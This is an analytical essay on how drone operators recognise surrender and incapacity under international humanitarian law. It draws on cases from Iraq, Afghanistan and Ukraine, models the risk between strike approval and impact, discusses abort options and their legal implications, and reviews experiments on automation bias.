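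Other aircrews in Iraq accepted surrenders. Six weeks earlier, a helicopter crew fired eight rockets at a truck belonging to men allegedly planting a bomb. Two men got out and surrendered, and ground troops detained them. In another log, two aircraft crews watched a surrendering insurgent until troops arrived. The Bureau reports that helicopter crews waited for ground forces in other cases too, so at least some crews had a workable way to accept surrenders. Channel 4 News could not independently verify the logs.

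DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the governance of armed forces, divides surrender into attempted, processing and completed phases in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (2023). These phases are useful for analysing drone operations because a remote operator may be able to accept an attempted surrender but nearly always needs someone else to complete it.

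#### The Iraqis on Faylaka Island

The best-known early surrender to a drone took place in 1991 on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait. According to the US Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, the battleship Missouri had shelled the Iraqi defences with the help of a Pioneer drone. The battleship Wisconsin then flew its own Pioneer low over the island so that the defenders would hear it and expect more shells. They waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets, and the drone's crew asked the captain what to do with the Iraqis.

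The details are uncertain. A naval history on a US Department of Defense website credits the Missouri's drone instead, places the event after the ceasefire, and says hundreds of soldiers waved white flags. *Drone of the Day* says its author "completely debunked" the story in his book *Unmanned*, but does not give his reasons. If something like it did happen, it was an easy case, because the drone was low and unarmed, the signals were large, and enough people were making them to rule out most misunderstandings.

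### What the crews saw in Uruzgan

The Uruzgan strike of 21 February 2010 shows that hours of surveillance may not prevent an attack on civilians. A Predator crew in Nevada spent three and a half hours following three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians through the Afghan province of Uruzgan. US special forces were in a village some miles away and had overheard a radio call for fighters to gather. Helicopters attacked the vehicles and killed up to 23 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Some later accounts put the number at no more than 16.

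The picture was poor. The Predator was flying at 14,000 feet (4.3 km), first at night and then at dawn, and most of the time its camera could cover only two of the three vehicles. When the passengers got out by a river, the men and women looked the same on infrared. The passengers prayed, and the camera operator took this as proof that they were Taliban.

But image analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported at least one child, then two. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which draws on the military's investigation file, reports that the camera operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts had not said "possible" child, and he passed on their report as "two possible children". Later the count was 21 men of military age, no women and one adolescent. The sergeant relaying messages to the ground commander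 replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Cockburn writes that nobody told the helicopter crews about any children.

The US military's investigation concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, in the Lawrence Journal-World, quotes a US spokesman as saying that the crew "did not report the ambiguity of what they were seeing". The second criticism seems more useful, because a crew can report that the picture is unclear even when it cannot get a better one. Under the rule that a person is considered a civilian in case of doubt, reporting that doubt could have stopped the strike.

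The first and fourth conditions are therefore less separate than they seem. People who expect to see an enemy and are looking forward to the attack will tend to see one in a blurred picture. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) uses the case to challenge the idea that protecting civilians mainly requires making armies comply with the law, because that idea ignores how armies achieve compliance in practice. The same challenge applies to a confirmation rule if operators learn to supply whatever description makes approval possible.

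After the first missiles hit, survivors climbed out and women waved brightly coloured scarves. The helicopter crews then recognised what the drone crew had missed and stopped firing, but too late for most of the victims. The helicopter crews were closer, it was daylight, and they could see colour. They were also willing to stop, although their orders still allowed them to attack.

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

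In late 2022 the Ukrainian government's "I Want to Live" project, which encourages Russian soldiers to give themselves up, published instructions for surrendering to a drone. A soldier who had arranged his surrender in advance would meet a small drone, raise his hands and follow it to Ukrainian troops. This removes most of the difficulty of recognising surrender, because the operator expects it and the soldier knows which signal to give.

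In a harder case near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench gestured to one of the Ukrainian drones attacking him that he wanted to surrender, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Ukrainians held their fire and dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, which he did until he reached their lines. Nobody had arranged this beforehand. The drone was close, the operators could watch him for a while, and the Ukrainian commander preferred capturing him to killing him.

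Ground robots can get even closer. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By its account, one robot exploded at the soldiers' dugout, and when another approached, the survivors surrendered and followed drones to Ukrainian lines. The brigade had strong reason to publicise the story, but it is plausible that an operator could recognise the surrender, since a camera a few metres away at head height can easily show raised hands.

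These cases suggest that surrender to a remote operator can work if the camera is near, the operator has time and somebody has a plan for the prisoner. They provide much less evidence about a wounded man lying in a field, who cannot follow a drone.

### Kherson

Operators can also see their targets clearly and attack anyway. In May 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up, reported that Russian forces had used small drones since July 2024 to attack civilians in and around the city of Kherson, along more than 100 km of the Dnipro's right bank. It found that the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds. The victims included people walking, cycling and driving. Drones also attacked ambulances.

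The drones carried cameras that sent live video to their operators, and Russian Telegram channels published footage of attacks. The commission concluded that the operators had deliberately targeted civilians and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians.

The commission found the attacks to be widespread and systematic. Some operators may have misjudged whom they were looking at, but that cannot explain a pattern this large. Because a human steered these drones into people he could see, each attack would have met the requirement of human confirmation, as would an attack on a soldier with his hands in the air.

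Better cameras do not prevent deliberate attacks on civilians. Discipline, orders and the threat of prosecution might, but a confirmation rule supports these only by making it easier to identify who decided to attack. Where commanders want civilians killed, an operator who refuses is more likely to be punished than one who complies.

### What the cases leave out

None of this shows how often operators recognise surrender or how often they refuse to strike. An operator who notices that a man is wounded and flies on to look for someone else may leave no record, since there is no attack to report. Armies publish accepted surrenders because they make good propaganda, but the Telegram channels in Kherson had no reason to post videos of people the operators had spared.

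The Iraq logs are a broader source, because soldiers wrote them for internal use, but journalists searched nearly 400,000 of them for notable cases rather than taking a sample. The logs are also incomplete. Leaked video from July 2004 shows an Apache crew killing a man who had left his car and appeared to be surrendering. The log of that attack omits both his gesture and his leaving the car.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge the failures. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* described a blurry, shorter figure, briefly visible about two and a half minutes before the explosion. Someone who knows that children died will look for that figure and probably see a child, but the people watching live did not know where in the picture to look.

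An army could test in peacetime whether its operators can recognise surrender and incapacity. Soldiers could act out surrenders, injuries and ordinary fighting in front of its drones, at realistic distances and at night, while the army counts how many the operators identify correctly. Operators' willingness to refuse an attack is much harder to test, because everyone in an exercise knows that the person on the screen won't be killed.

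## Surrender between approval and impact

An operator may watch a soldier closely, correctly judge that he is still fighting, and approve a strike, but the soldier may drop his rifle before the weapon kills him. In that case, the first four conditions for protection are met, but the fifth is not, because the judgment is out of date at impact. The risk depends on how long the weapon takes to arrive, how quickly people's status changes, and whether anyone can still call off the strike.

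### How long weapons take to arrive

The approval-to-impact interval runs from the operator's confirmation to the moment the weapon strikes. It can have four parts:

- Queueing, while an approved strike waits for a free weapon or for other strikes ahead of it.
- Release, while the crew gets into position and fires.
- Flight, while the weapon travels towards the target.
- The terminal phase, when the weapon homes in on the target and the operator may no longer be able to turn it away.

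Armies can cut most of the first two parts of the interval by approving late. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014; newer edition 2019) sets out the US procedure for air attacks close to friendly troops. A controller clearing attacks one at a time gives the final clearance, "cleared hot", only after the crew reports that it is starting its attack run, so nearly all of the interval is flight. The manual's sample radio scripts give flight times of 14 seconds for a Hellfire missile fired from a helicopter and 24 seconds for a laser-guided bomb. Schmitt and King, who wrote about the law on diverting such weapons in 2018, give a range from under 30 seconds to over a minute.

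Artillery shells take about as long to reach their target. Ignoring air resistance, a shell that lands at the height it was fired from is in the air for √(2R tan θ / g) seconds, where R is the range in metres, θ is the barrel's angle above horizontal and g is 9.81 m/s². At a range of 10 km, this gives about 27 seconds with the barrel at 20 degrees and 45 seconds at 45 degrees.

For small attack drones, the interval can be far longer or far shorter. Military Machine's *The Anatomy of an FPV Attack Drone* gives a cruising speed of 80 km/h and a usual launch distance of 3 to 7 km for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using the drone's own camera. The interval is roughly two to five minutes if the pilot approves the strike at launch, but about three seconds if the pilot approves it only when the targeted person is in view 65 metres ahead.

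Loitering munitions can lengthen the time between approval and impact even further. The Switchblade 300, a small American one, can circle for about 20 minutes, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. AeroVironment's page for a larger model, the *Switchblade 600*, lists more than 40 minutes of flight and a cruising speed of 104 km/h, so it takes nearly six minutes to fly 10 km.

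With drones and loitering munitions, the time between approval and impact therefore depends mainly on when the operator approves. Under a confirmation rule that doesn't specify when the operator must approve, a judgment made twenty minutes before impact would count the same as one made three seconds before.

### How likely a change is

If a targeted person's status changes at a constant average rate r, the chance that it changes at least once within time t is 1 − exp(−rt). For one change every two minutes on average (r = 0.5 per minute), the chance is about 2.5% over 3 seconds, 19% over 25 seconds and 99% over 10 minutes.

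The rate of 0.5 is only an illustration. The table also shows a rate one tenth as high.

| Weapon and moment of approval | Interval | Chance at 0.5 per minute | Chance at 0.05 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, approval 65 m from the target | 3 s | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Hellfire, approval just before firing | 14 s | 11% | 1.2% |
| Laser-guided bomb, approval just before release | 24 s | 18% | 2.0% |
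| Artillery shell, 10 km at 45 degrees | 45 s | 31% | 3.7% |
| Small drone, approval at launch from 5 km | 3 min 45 s | 85% | 17% |
| Switchblade 600, approval at launch from 10 km | 5 min 46 s | 94% | 25% |
| Switchblade 300, approval 20 minutes before impact | 20 min | over 99% | 63% |

No published figure shows which column is closer to the truth. The ICRC's remark that status can change "within seconds" doesn't indicate how often it does. DroneXL (2023) reports that a Ukrainian hotline for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender received more than 17,000 inquiries in about nine months. That suggests many soldiers think about surrendering, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many were under attack and for how long.

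A surrender rate of 0.5 per minute is almost certainly too high for soldiers in general. At that rate, only about 11 soldiers in a platoon of 30 would still be fighting after two minutes, which happens in few battles. The rate may be about right, or even too low, for the minute after a grenade lands in a trench.

An army with recordings of its own strikes could measure how often people surrender or collapse between approval and impact. It would count these cases and divide by the total time that people were in view during that interval. If operators watched 200 people for 30 seconds each, and 5 of them surrendered or collapsed, the rate would be 5 in 100 minutes, or 0.05 per minute. The army would have to include strikes that operators called off, because those are the ones in which somebody noticed a surrender.

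The constant rate is also a simplification. A soldier can't surrender while asleep, but he may when a drone's approach wakes him. Surrenders to drones probably cluster in the last seconds of the approach, so cutting the interval from ten minutes to ten seconds may help less than the formula implies.

### What an operator can still do

An attack is easy to stop until the weapon is released. Under the US procedure, the controller keeps the authority to abort in all cases, and anyone on the radio net who thinks an abort is necessary should call one.

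Once the weapon is on its way, the operator can only call off the strike. If he looks away or the radio fails, the weapon usually kills the person on the screen.

#### Steering a missile away

A laser-guided missile flies towards a spot of laser light that an operator holds on the target. The operator can divert the missile by moving the spot to a place where the explosion will do less harm. Pilots call this "shift cold". If the operator switches the laser off instead, the missile may lose its lock and fly unpredictably.

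The time available to divert a missile is shorter than its flight, because someone has to notice the change, decide and move the laser, and the missile then needs time to turn. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want the decision very early in the flight and call diversion a last resort for rare cases. They also require the ground commander to authorise it beforehand and set conditions for the alternative point of impact. The crew may not divert the missile without the controller's approval.

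That rule requires the person who wants to spare someone to get permission. It has a good reason, since a diverted missile has to land somewhere and may hit friendly troops or civilians. But for an attack on a man in an empty field, it makes sense to authorise a diversion routinely before firing.

Whether crews can divert a weapon also depends on its type. According to the US manual, the Hellfire is suitable for diversion, but crews should not try it with the Paveway II and GBU-54 bombs. Schmitt and King discuss both of these laser-guided bombs as candidates for diversion, but note that a missile generally turns more sharply than a bomb and that a 2,000-pound bomb has to move much further to spare anyone. Crews usually cannot divert a bomb that steers to satellite coordinates. One version of the Hellfire, which CSIS describes as "fire-and-forget", has its own radar seeker, so the operator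 has no laser spot to move.

#### Waving off a loitering munition

Loitering munitions are easier to stop because they fly more slowly and can circle back. Switchblade operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then attack again, according to the manufacturer's press release, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020). The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* also gives the limit as a few seconds before impact.

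At 160 km/h, the top speed that AeroVironment gives for the Switchblade 600, the munition travels about 130 metres in three seconds. If the strike can't be called off in its last three seconds, a soldier who first sees the munition at 100 metres and raises his hands would be too late to stop it.

#### Turning a small drone aside

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone can steer it until impact, or very nearly. Tribunal for Putin's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* explains that the live picture lets the operator change the drone's direction as it approaches a person. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, points out that this should in theory help operators spare civilians, but the attacks around Kherson showed that it protects only people the pilot is willing to spare.

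Drones that drop grenades give the operator more chances to stop an attack when someone surrenders, because each drop is a separate decision and a grenade released at 30 metres falls for only about 2.5 seconds. The Russian soldier who surrendered near Bakhmut in May 2023 was already under attack by such drones when he signalled. DroneXL reports that the Ukrainian commander, Colonel Pavlo Fedosenko, then ordered, "Try to take him alive". If a single munition had been diving at the soldier without a working link, the operator could not have acted on that order.

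#### When the link fails

To abort a strike, an operator needs two working links, one to carry video back from the drone and one to carry the command to it. Both are weak points on cheap drones. About a quarter of FPV drones have a fault that stops them taking off, most often in the control receiver or the video transmitter, according to an account in War on the Rocks. Crews usually find these faults before launch, so the figure does not show how often aborts fail in flight. Radio-controlled drones also tend to send an intermittent picture full of static, according to the defence news site TWZ, whereas those trailing a fibre-optic cable send a very clear one.

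Designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses its control link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone that locks on to its target and continues after losing the signal. Armies want the feature for this reason, but it also means the operator can no longer call off the attack once the link is lost. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that drones made by KrattWorks can return home when jamming cuts off satellite navigation, or fly on until they pick it up again. Software could similarly break off the attack when the control link is lost.

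#### What an abort is worth

The ability to abort reduces the risk but cannot remove it. Suppose a weapon flies for 25 seconds, and the operator can divert it during the first 20 and catches four out of five status changes in that time. If changes occur at a rate of 0.5 per minute, the chance of hitting someone whose status has changed falls from about 19% to 6.5%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the last five seconds, when even a perfectly attentive operator could not divert the weapon. If jamming cuts the link at launch, the chance returns to about 19%.

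### What the law requires during the flight

Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. For a weapon in flight, the duty depends on what the attacker can see and what he can still do.

#### The change is visible and the weapon can turn

An operator who sees a person surrender and can safely divert the weapon must do so. Schmitt and King reach the same conclusion about strikes that would cause excessive harm to civilians, arguing that a duty to divert is hard to deny when the attacker can divert the weapon and has a clearly safer place to send it.

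A surrendering soldier must rely mainly on Article 41, but Schmitt and King's reasoning still helps him. They treat the attack as continuing while the weapon is in the air. If they are right, an operator who recognises the surrender and keeps the laser on the man is attacking someone hors de combat. The decision is also simpler than one about civilian harm, because the operator does not have to weigh the man's life against the value of hitting him.

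The case is less simple if one member of a squad surrenders while the other nine fight on. The nine are still lawful targets, and the rule against excessive incidental harm protects civilians, not soldiers who surrender. A missile aimed at the squad may therefore be lawful even though it will kill the man who is surrendering. A drone that can pick out individuals should at least leave him alone.

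Diverting a missile can be legally problematic because the new point of impact may be a civilian object. In Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*, the legal scholar Adil Haque notes that the law forbids directing attacks at civilian objects, even an empty car park. He doubts that treating the diversion as part of the original attack solves the problem. An operator who steered the missile towards a popular civilian figure could make the same argument, and that would plainly be illegal. Haque prefers to treat a diversion made only to spare people as cancelling the attack, since it is no longer violence against the enemy. The attacker must still minimise the harm the diverted missile causes.

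*Scenario 27*, part of the legal toolkit of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, takes a stricter view. It argues that diverting a missile can cancel one attack and begin another, so sending the missile into an empty car park appears to breach the ban on attacking civilian objects. It accepts that this leaves the attacker with conflicting duties and suggests that he might have a defence. Haque's reading is more sensible, because a rule against hitting an empty car park should not discourage anyone from sparing a life. A small drone largely avoids the problem, since its pilot can usually make it climb away.

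#### The change is visible but too late

If a man raises his hands one second before impact, nobody can be blamed for failing to turn the missile in that second. That excuse does not cover an operator who could have acted ten seconds earlier but was waiting for permission, or the army that made him wait. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted by Schmitt and King, says that subordinates generally may not cancel an attack against specific orders just because they disagree with the commander about proportionality, but that when new information points to civilian casualties, subordinate commanders must report it promptly or, in appropriate circumstances, cancel the attack. Schmitt and King add that subordinates should generally have the authority to cancel in light of new information. Drone operators should have that authority before they launch.

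The reason the strike could not be stopped in time also matters. An army that could have used a divertible weapon without any real disadvantage has a weaker excuse than one that had only unguided rockets. Choosing a weapon that could not be diverted may still have been lawful, because the duty to choose less harmful weapons concerns civilians. If the man survives, the fact that he surrendered too late to stop the first strike does not entitle the crew to strike again.

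#### Nobody is watching

The cancellation duty is weakest when the operator isn't watching, since a surrender cannot "become apparent" to someone who has switched to another screen. Article 41 partly addresses this because it covers surrenders the attacker should have recognised. If the weapon sent a picture and the operator had no good reason to look away, he should have seen the raised hands, but without a picture he could not have.

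An army could therefore reduce its duties by buying weapons that send back less information. The general duties to take constant care and do everything feasible to verify targets count against this, but they are vague about how long someone has to keep watching. A confirmation rule could settle this by requiring the operator to watch until the weapon can no longer be stopped.

Keeping the link open is also risky because the enemy may try to use it. An enemy that could fake the abort command could turn away every strike. CCDCOE suggests that feasible precautions may include protecting a missile's control system against hackers, though it acknowledges that no state has explicitly said so.

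### What is new about the interval

Every weapon that leaves the attacker's hand takes time to reach its target, and a long delay alone cannot make a strike unlawful. A rifle bullet travels 300 metres in about 0.4 seconds, during which the chance that the target's status changes is about 0.3% even at the high rate. The rifleman cannot call the bullet back, and nobody thinks he should need to. An ordinary shell takes much longer and the gunners cannot call it back either, yet armies have lawfully used artillery against soldiers for as long as the modern rules have existed.

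Unlike a shell, a drone can follow a person. A man who walks away from a trench with his hands up may survive a shell fired at it, but a drone locked on to him can still kill him after he has left the fighting, on an approval given before he surrendered.

A drone operator can often shorten the delay between approval and impact by waiting until the drone is close to the target before he approves the strike. Gunners cannot shorten a shell's flight nearly as much. The camera that guides the drone also lets the operator see a surrender that a gun crew 10 km away would miss.

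Requiring the operator to use the camera and controls he already has is a much smaller demand than banning drones whenever a late surrender is possible. A ban could do real harm by penalising the more precise weapon, since an army forbidden to use a drone might use a howitzer instead.

### Keeping an approval fresh

#### Approvals that expire

An approval could expire after a fixed time or a single attempt, and the weapon would then have to break off and wait for a new one. US air controllers already apply a similar limit when they call "cleared hot", which covers one pass. An aircraft that comes round again needs a new clearance. "Cleared to engage" is closer to a standing permission, because it lets aircraft attack repeatedly within limits the controller sets.

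To keep the chance of a change below p, the approval should last no longer than −ln(1 − p)/r, where r is the rate at which changes occur. For p = 5%, that is about 6 seconds if r is 0.5 per minute and 62 seconds if r is 0.05 per minute. Without a measured rate, any time limit is partly a guess, though almost any would rule out a twenty-minute-old approval.

Letting approvals expire takes little human attention if most strikes happen within the time limit. The weapon's own clock can enforce the limit, so the weapon needs a communications link only to renew an approval. But expiry does not protect someone who surrenders while the approval is still valid. It also works better for a drone that can turn away than for a missile already in flight. Before launching a missile, the army would have to make sure that its flight would be shorter than the limit.

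#### A second approval near the target

The operator could approve twice, once to send the weapon towards a person and again just before the terminal phase. The Switchblade already has a step of this kind. According to ASDNews, a human must complete an arming sequence that confirms the target before the weapon attacks.

The second look is usually better because the camera is closer. If it comes ten seconds before impact, the chance of a later change is 8% at the high rate, compared with 94% for approval at launch from 10 km. The camera may also show a raised hand that was invisible from a distance, so the second approval helps with the first condition as well as the fifth.

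A second approval shortly before impact requires an operator to be free at that moment for each weapon, and two munitions arriving together may need the same operator at the same time. It also requires a working link near the target, where jamming may be worst. A munition that can circle for 20 minutes may be able to wait for the link to return. An FPV drone with a six-minute battery has little more than two minutes left after flying 5 km, so it will often be lost if the second approval fails.

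#### Consent held until impact

Under the strictest arrangement, the operator holds down a switch throughout the approach, and the weapon turns away if he lets go or the link drops, so the strike requires his consent almost until impact. If he needs one second to react and the link adds half a second, he cannot stop the strike in the last 1.5 seconds. The chance of a change in that time is about 1.2% at the high rate, provided the weapon can still turn away that late.

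Laser guidance resembles a held switch in that most laser-guided weapons need someone to keep the laser on the target until impact. But a weapon with a held switch should abort safely when the operator releases it, and a missile that loses the laser does not.

Held consent ties one operator to one weapon for the whole approach. It also lets the enemy stop any strike by breaking the link, unless the drone uses a fibre-optic cable. Letting the weapon continue through a dropout of a few seconds would prevent some needless aborts, but the operator would have no control during those seconds. Holding down a switch also proves only that the operator was present, since he could have been looking at something else.

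For drones and loitering munitions, a second approval that quickly expires is probably the best compromise. The weapon turns away if the link fails before that approval, but if the link fails afterwards, it may finish the attack on a judgment that is only seconds old. This keeps some of the military value of terminal guidance. A Hellfire with 14 seconds to fly doesn't allow time for a second approval, so its crew should approve the shot as late as possible, keep watching, and agree before firing where the missile will go if the target puts his hands up.

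## Automation bias: when approval follows the machine

The third condition for protection is that the operator judges independently of the machine. An operator who approves a strike only because the software labelled the man an enemy soldier has not judged anything himself, even if he had a sharp picture and approved the strike three seconds before impact. Psychologists have studied how people fail to judge independently of machines since the 1990s, at first mainly in aircraft cockpits.

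### Bias, trust and complacency

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. Michael Horowitz's Pentagon office worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. For example, the software marks a farmer as a soldier, and the operator approves the strike although the man is plainly holding a hoe. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the software did not alert him. For example, a soldier raises his hands, no warning appears, and the operator misses the surrender. Omission is probably the greater danger for people who surrender, because armies mostly want software to find targets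 rather than reasons to spare people.

An operator can follow a machine without being biased. If software identifies people correctly 99 times in 100 and he manages only 90, he may make fewer mistakes by accepting its answer whenever they differ. But if he always does so, the confirmation rule protects nobody, even if his trust is justified, because the same people would die without it.

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring in which the operator stops looking carefully because the system usually works. It often leads to automation bias, but an operator who studies the screen closely can still give the software's label too much weight against what he sees.

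The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry supports the narrower claim that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. On either account, the crew would have done better to rely on the system's data.

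### What a human check adds

Suppose software nominates 1,000 people for attack, 100 of them wrongly because they are civilians or have surrendered. If nobody checks, the army wrongly attacks all 100. An operator who rejects 70 of the wrong nominations reduces the wrongful attacks to 30, while one who mostly defers to the software and rejects only 20 still allows 80.

Rejections show judgment only if they fall mainly on the wrong nominations. An operator who rejected every fifth nomination without reviewing it would also spare about 20 of the 100 people wrongly nominated, but he would reject 180 of the 900 lawful targets too. The share of wrongful strikes would still be one in ten.

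An army therefore needs to know both the share of wrong nominations that its operators reject (c) and the share of lawful targets that they reject (f). With W wrong nominations and L lawful ones, it carries out W(1 − c) wrongful strikes and forgoes L × f lawful ones. If the operator who catches 70 of the 100 wrong nominations also rejects 5% of the 900 lawful targets, the army forgoes 45 lawful strikes.

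Operators can become worse at catching errors when the software improves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts wrong target nominations from 100 to 40, but operators come to trust the software and the share they catch falls from 70% to 20%. Wrongful strikes would then rise from 30 to 32.

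### What the experiments found

#### Simulated flights

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a laboratory experiment that compared students with and without a computer aid, 80 in all. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

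Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or about 65% of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

The students followed the aid even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate, but not out of blind faith. They estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

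Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. The aid helped with the many events it handled correctly and did harm in the few it got wrong. A confirmation rule requires a human because of those few cases.

The same pattern could weaken the earlier idea of requiring both software and an operator to approve each strike. If the software detects 80% of surrenders and the operator notices 70% of those it misses, together they catch 94%. If the operator relies on the software and notices only 20% of those it misses, they catch 84%.

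#### Simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

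The robot's advice was random, so it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, the students reversed their answer in 58% of cases and the online participants in 67%. Accuracy in these rounds fell from 72% to 54% among the students. Among the online participants it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing.

Participants deferred to the robot even after they had seen pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and after the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. The robot's appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box still changed 65% of online participants' answers.

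The result is less alarming than it sounds, because participants could not look at the symbol again and those who gave way had been only about 50% confident in their first answer. Someone that unsure has some reason to listen to a partner who seems competent. It was also somewhat harder to persuade participants to kill people they had first identified as civilians than to spare people they had first identified as enemies. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

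#### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

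People who knew least about AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI. But these figures include people who corrected a mistake, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

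A larger problem is that most participants were bad at the task. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and only two possible answers, they got an average of 2.65 right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart lose little accuracy by deferring to a machine.

In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn, with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same test to 236 of its cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that in the easier rounds cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

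The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in training (4.6%). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a better-tested aid more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. An army that oversells its software could mislead the same cadets.

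The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include trials in which people kept a correct answer that the algorithm agreed with, so it is probably a poor measure of distrust of machines.

#### Putting the results into the calculation

An operator can also approve a wrong nomination by making the same mistake as the machine, so the 8.3% figure alone understates how often wrong nominations would be approved. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the test, they would make the machine's mistake themselves in 23 of every 100 wrong nominations and abandon a correct answer in about 8 more, approving about 31 in all. The public got only 52% right in practice, so the same calculation gives 48 shared mistakes and 18 abandoned correct answers, or 66 approvals.

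The table also uses this method for Holbrook and colleagues' results, but for Skitka's students it gives the rate at which they followed wrong instructions.

| Who checks | Wrong nominations approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| Online participants (Holbrook and colleagues) | about 79 |
| Students (Holbrook and colleagues) | about 70 |
| Young members of the public (Kahn and colleagues) | about 66 |
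| Students (Skitka) | about 65 |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | about 31 |

These numbers are rough. The two from Holbrook and colleagues are probably a little high, because participants deferred to the machine less often when their first answer was right. None of the experiments involved recognising surrender or injury. But the invented figures of 30 and 80 are close to the two ends of the measured range.

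#### Students and trained crews

The gap between the cadets and everyone else suggests that experiments on students and online panels overstate how often a trained crew would follow bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn's later study is evidence against their earlier argument that the public was a fair substitute for soldiers because there was no reason to expect soldiers to do this task differently.

But the cadets also differed from drone crews. They took a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. No commander was waiting for an answer. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Software that an army used would presumably be right far more often, so operators would have more reason to stop checking it.

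Professional experience does not remove the problem. In simulated flights run by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots made both kinds of error. Some later remembered seeing evidence that confirmed the computer's message, although none had appeared. A drone operator could likewise sincerely but wrongly report having seen a rifle.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, many participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none who received a robot's advice described following it blindly. These findings call for caution because people may well resist a machine that tells them whom it is right to kill, but may be less wary of one that labels a man "combatant", although in practice the label can settle whether to kill him.

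### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

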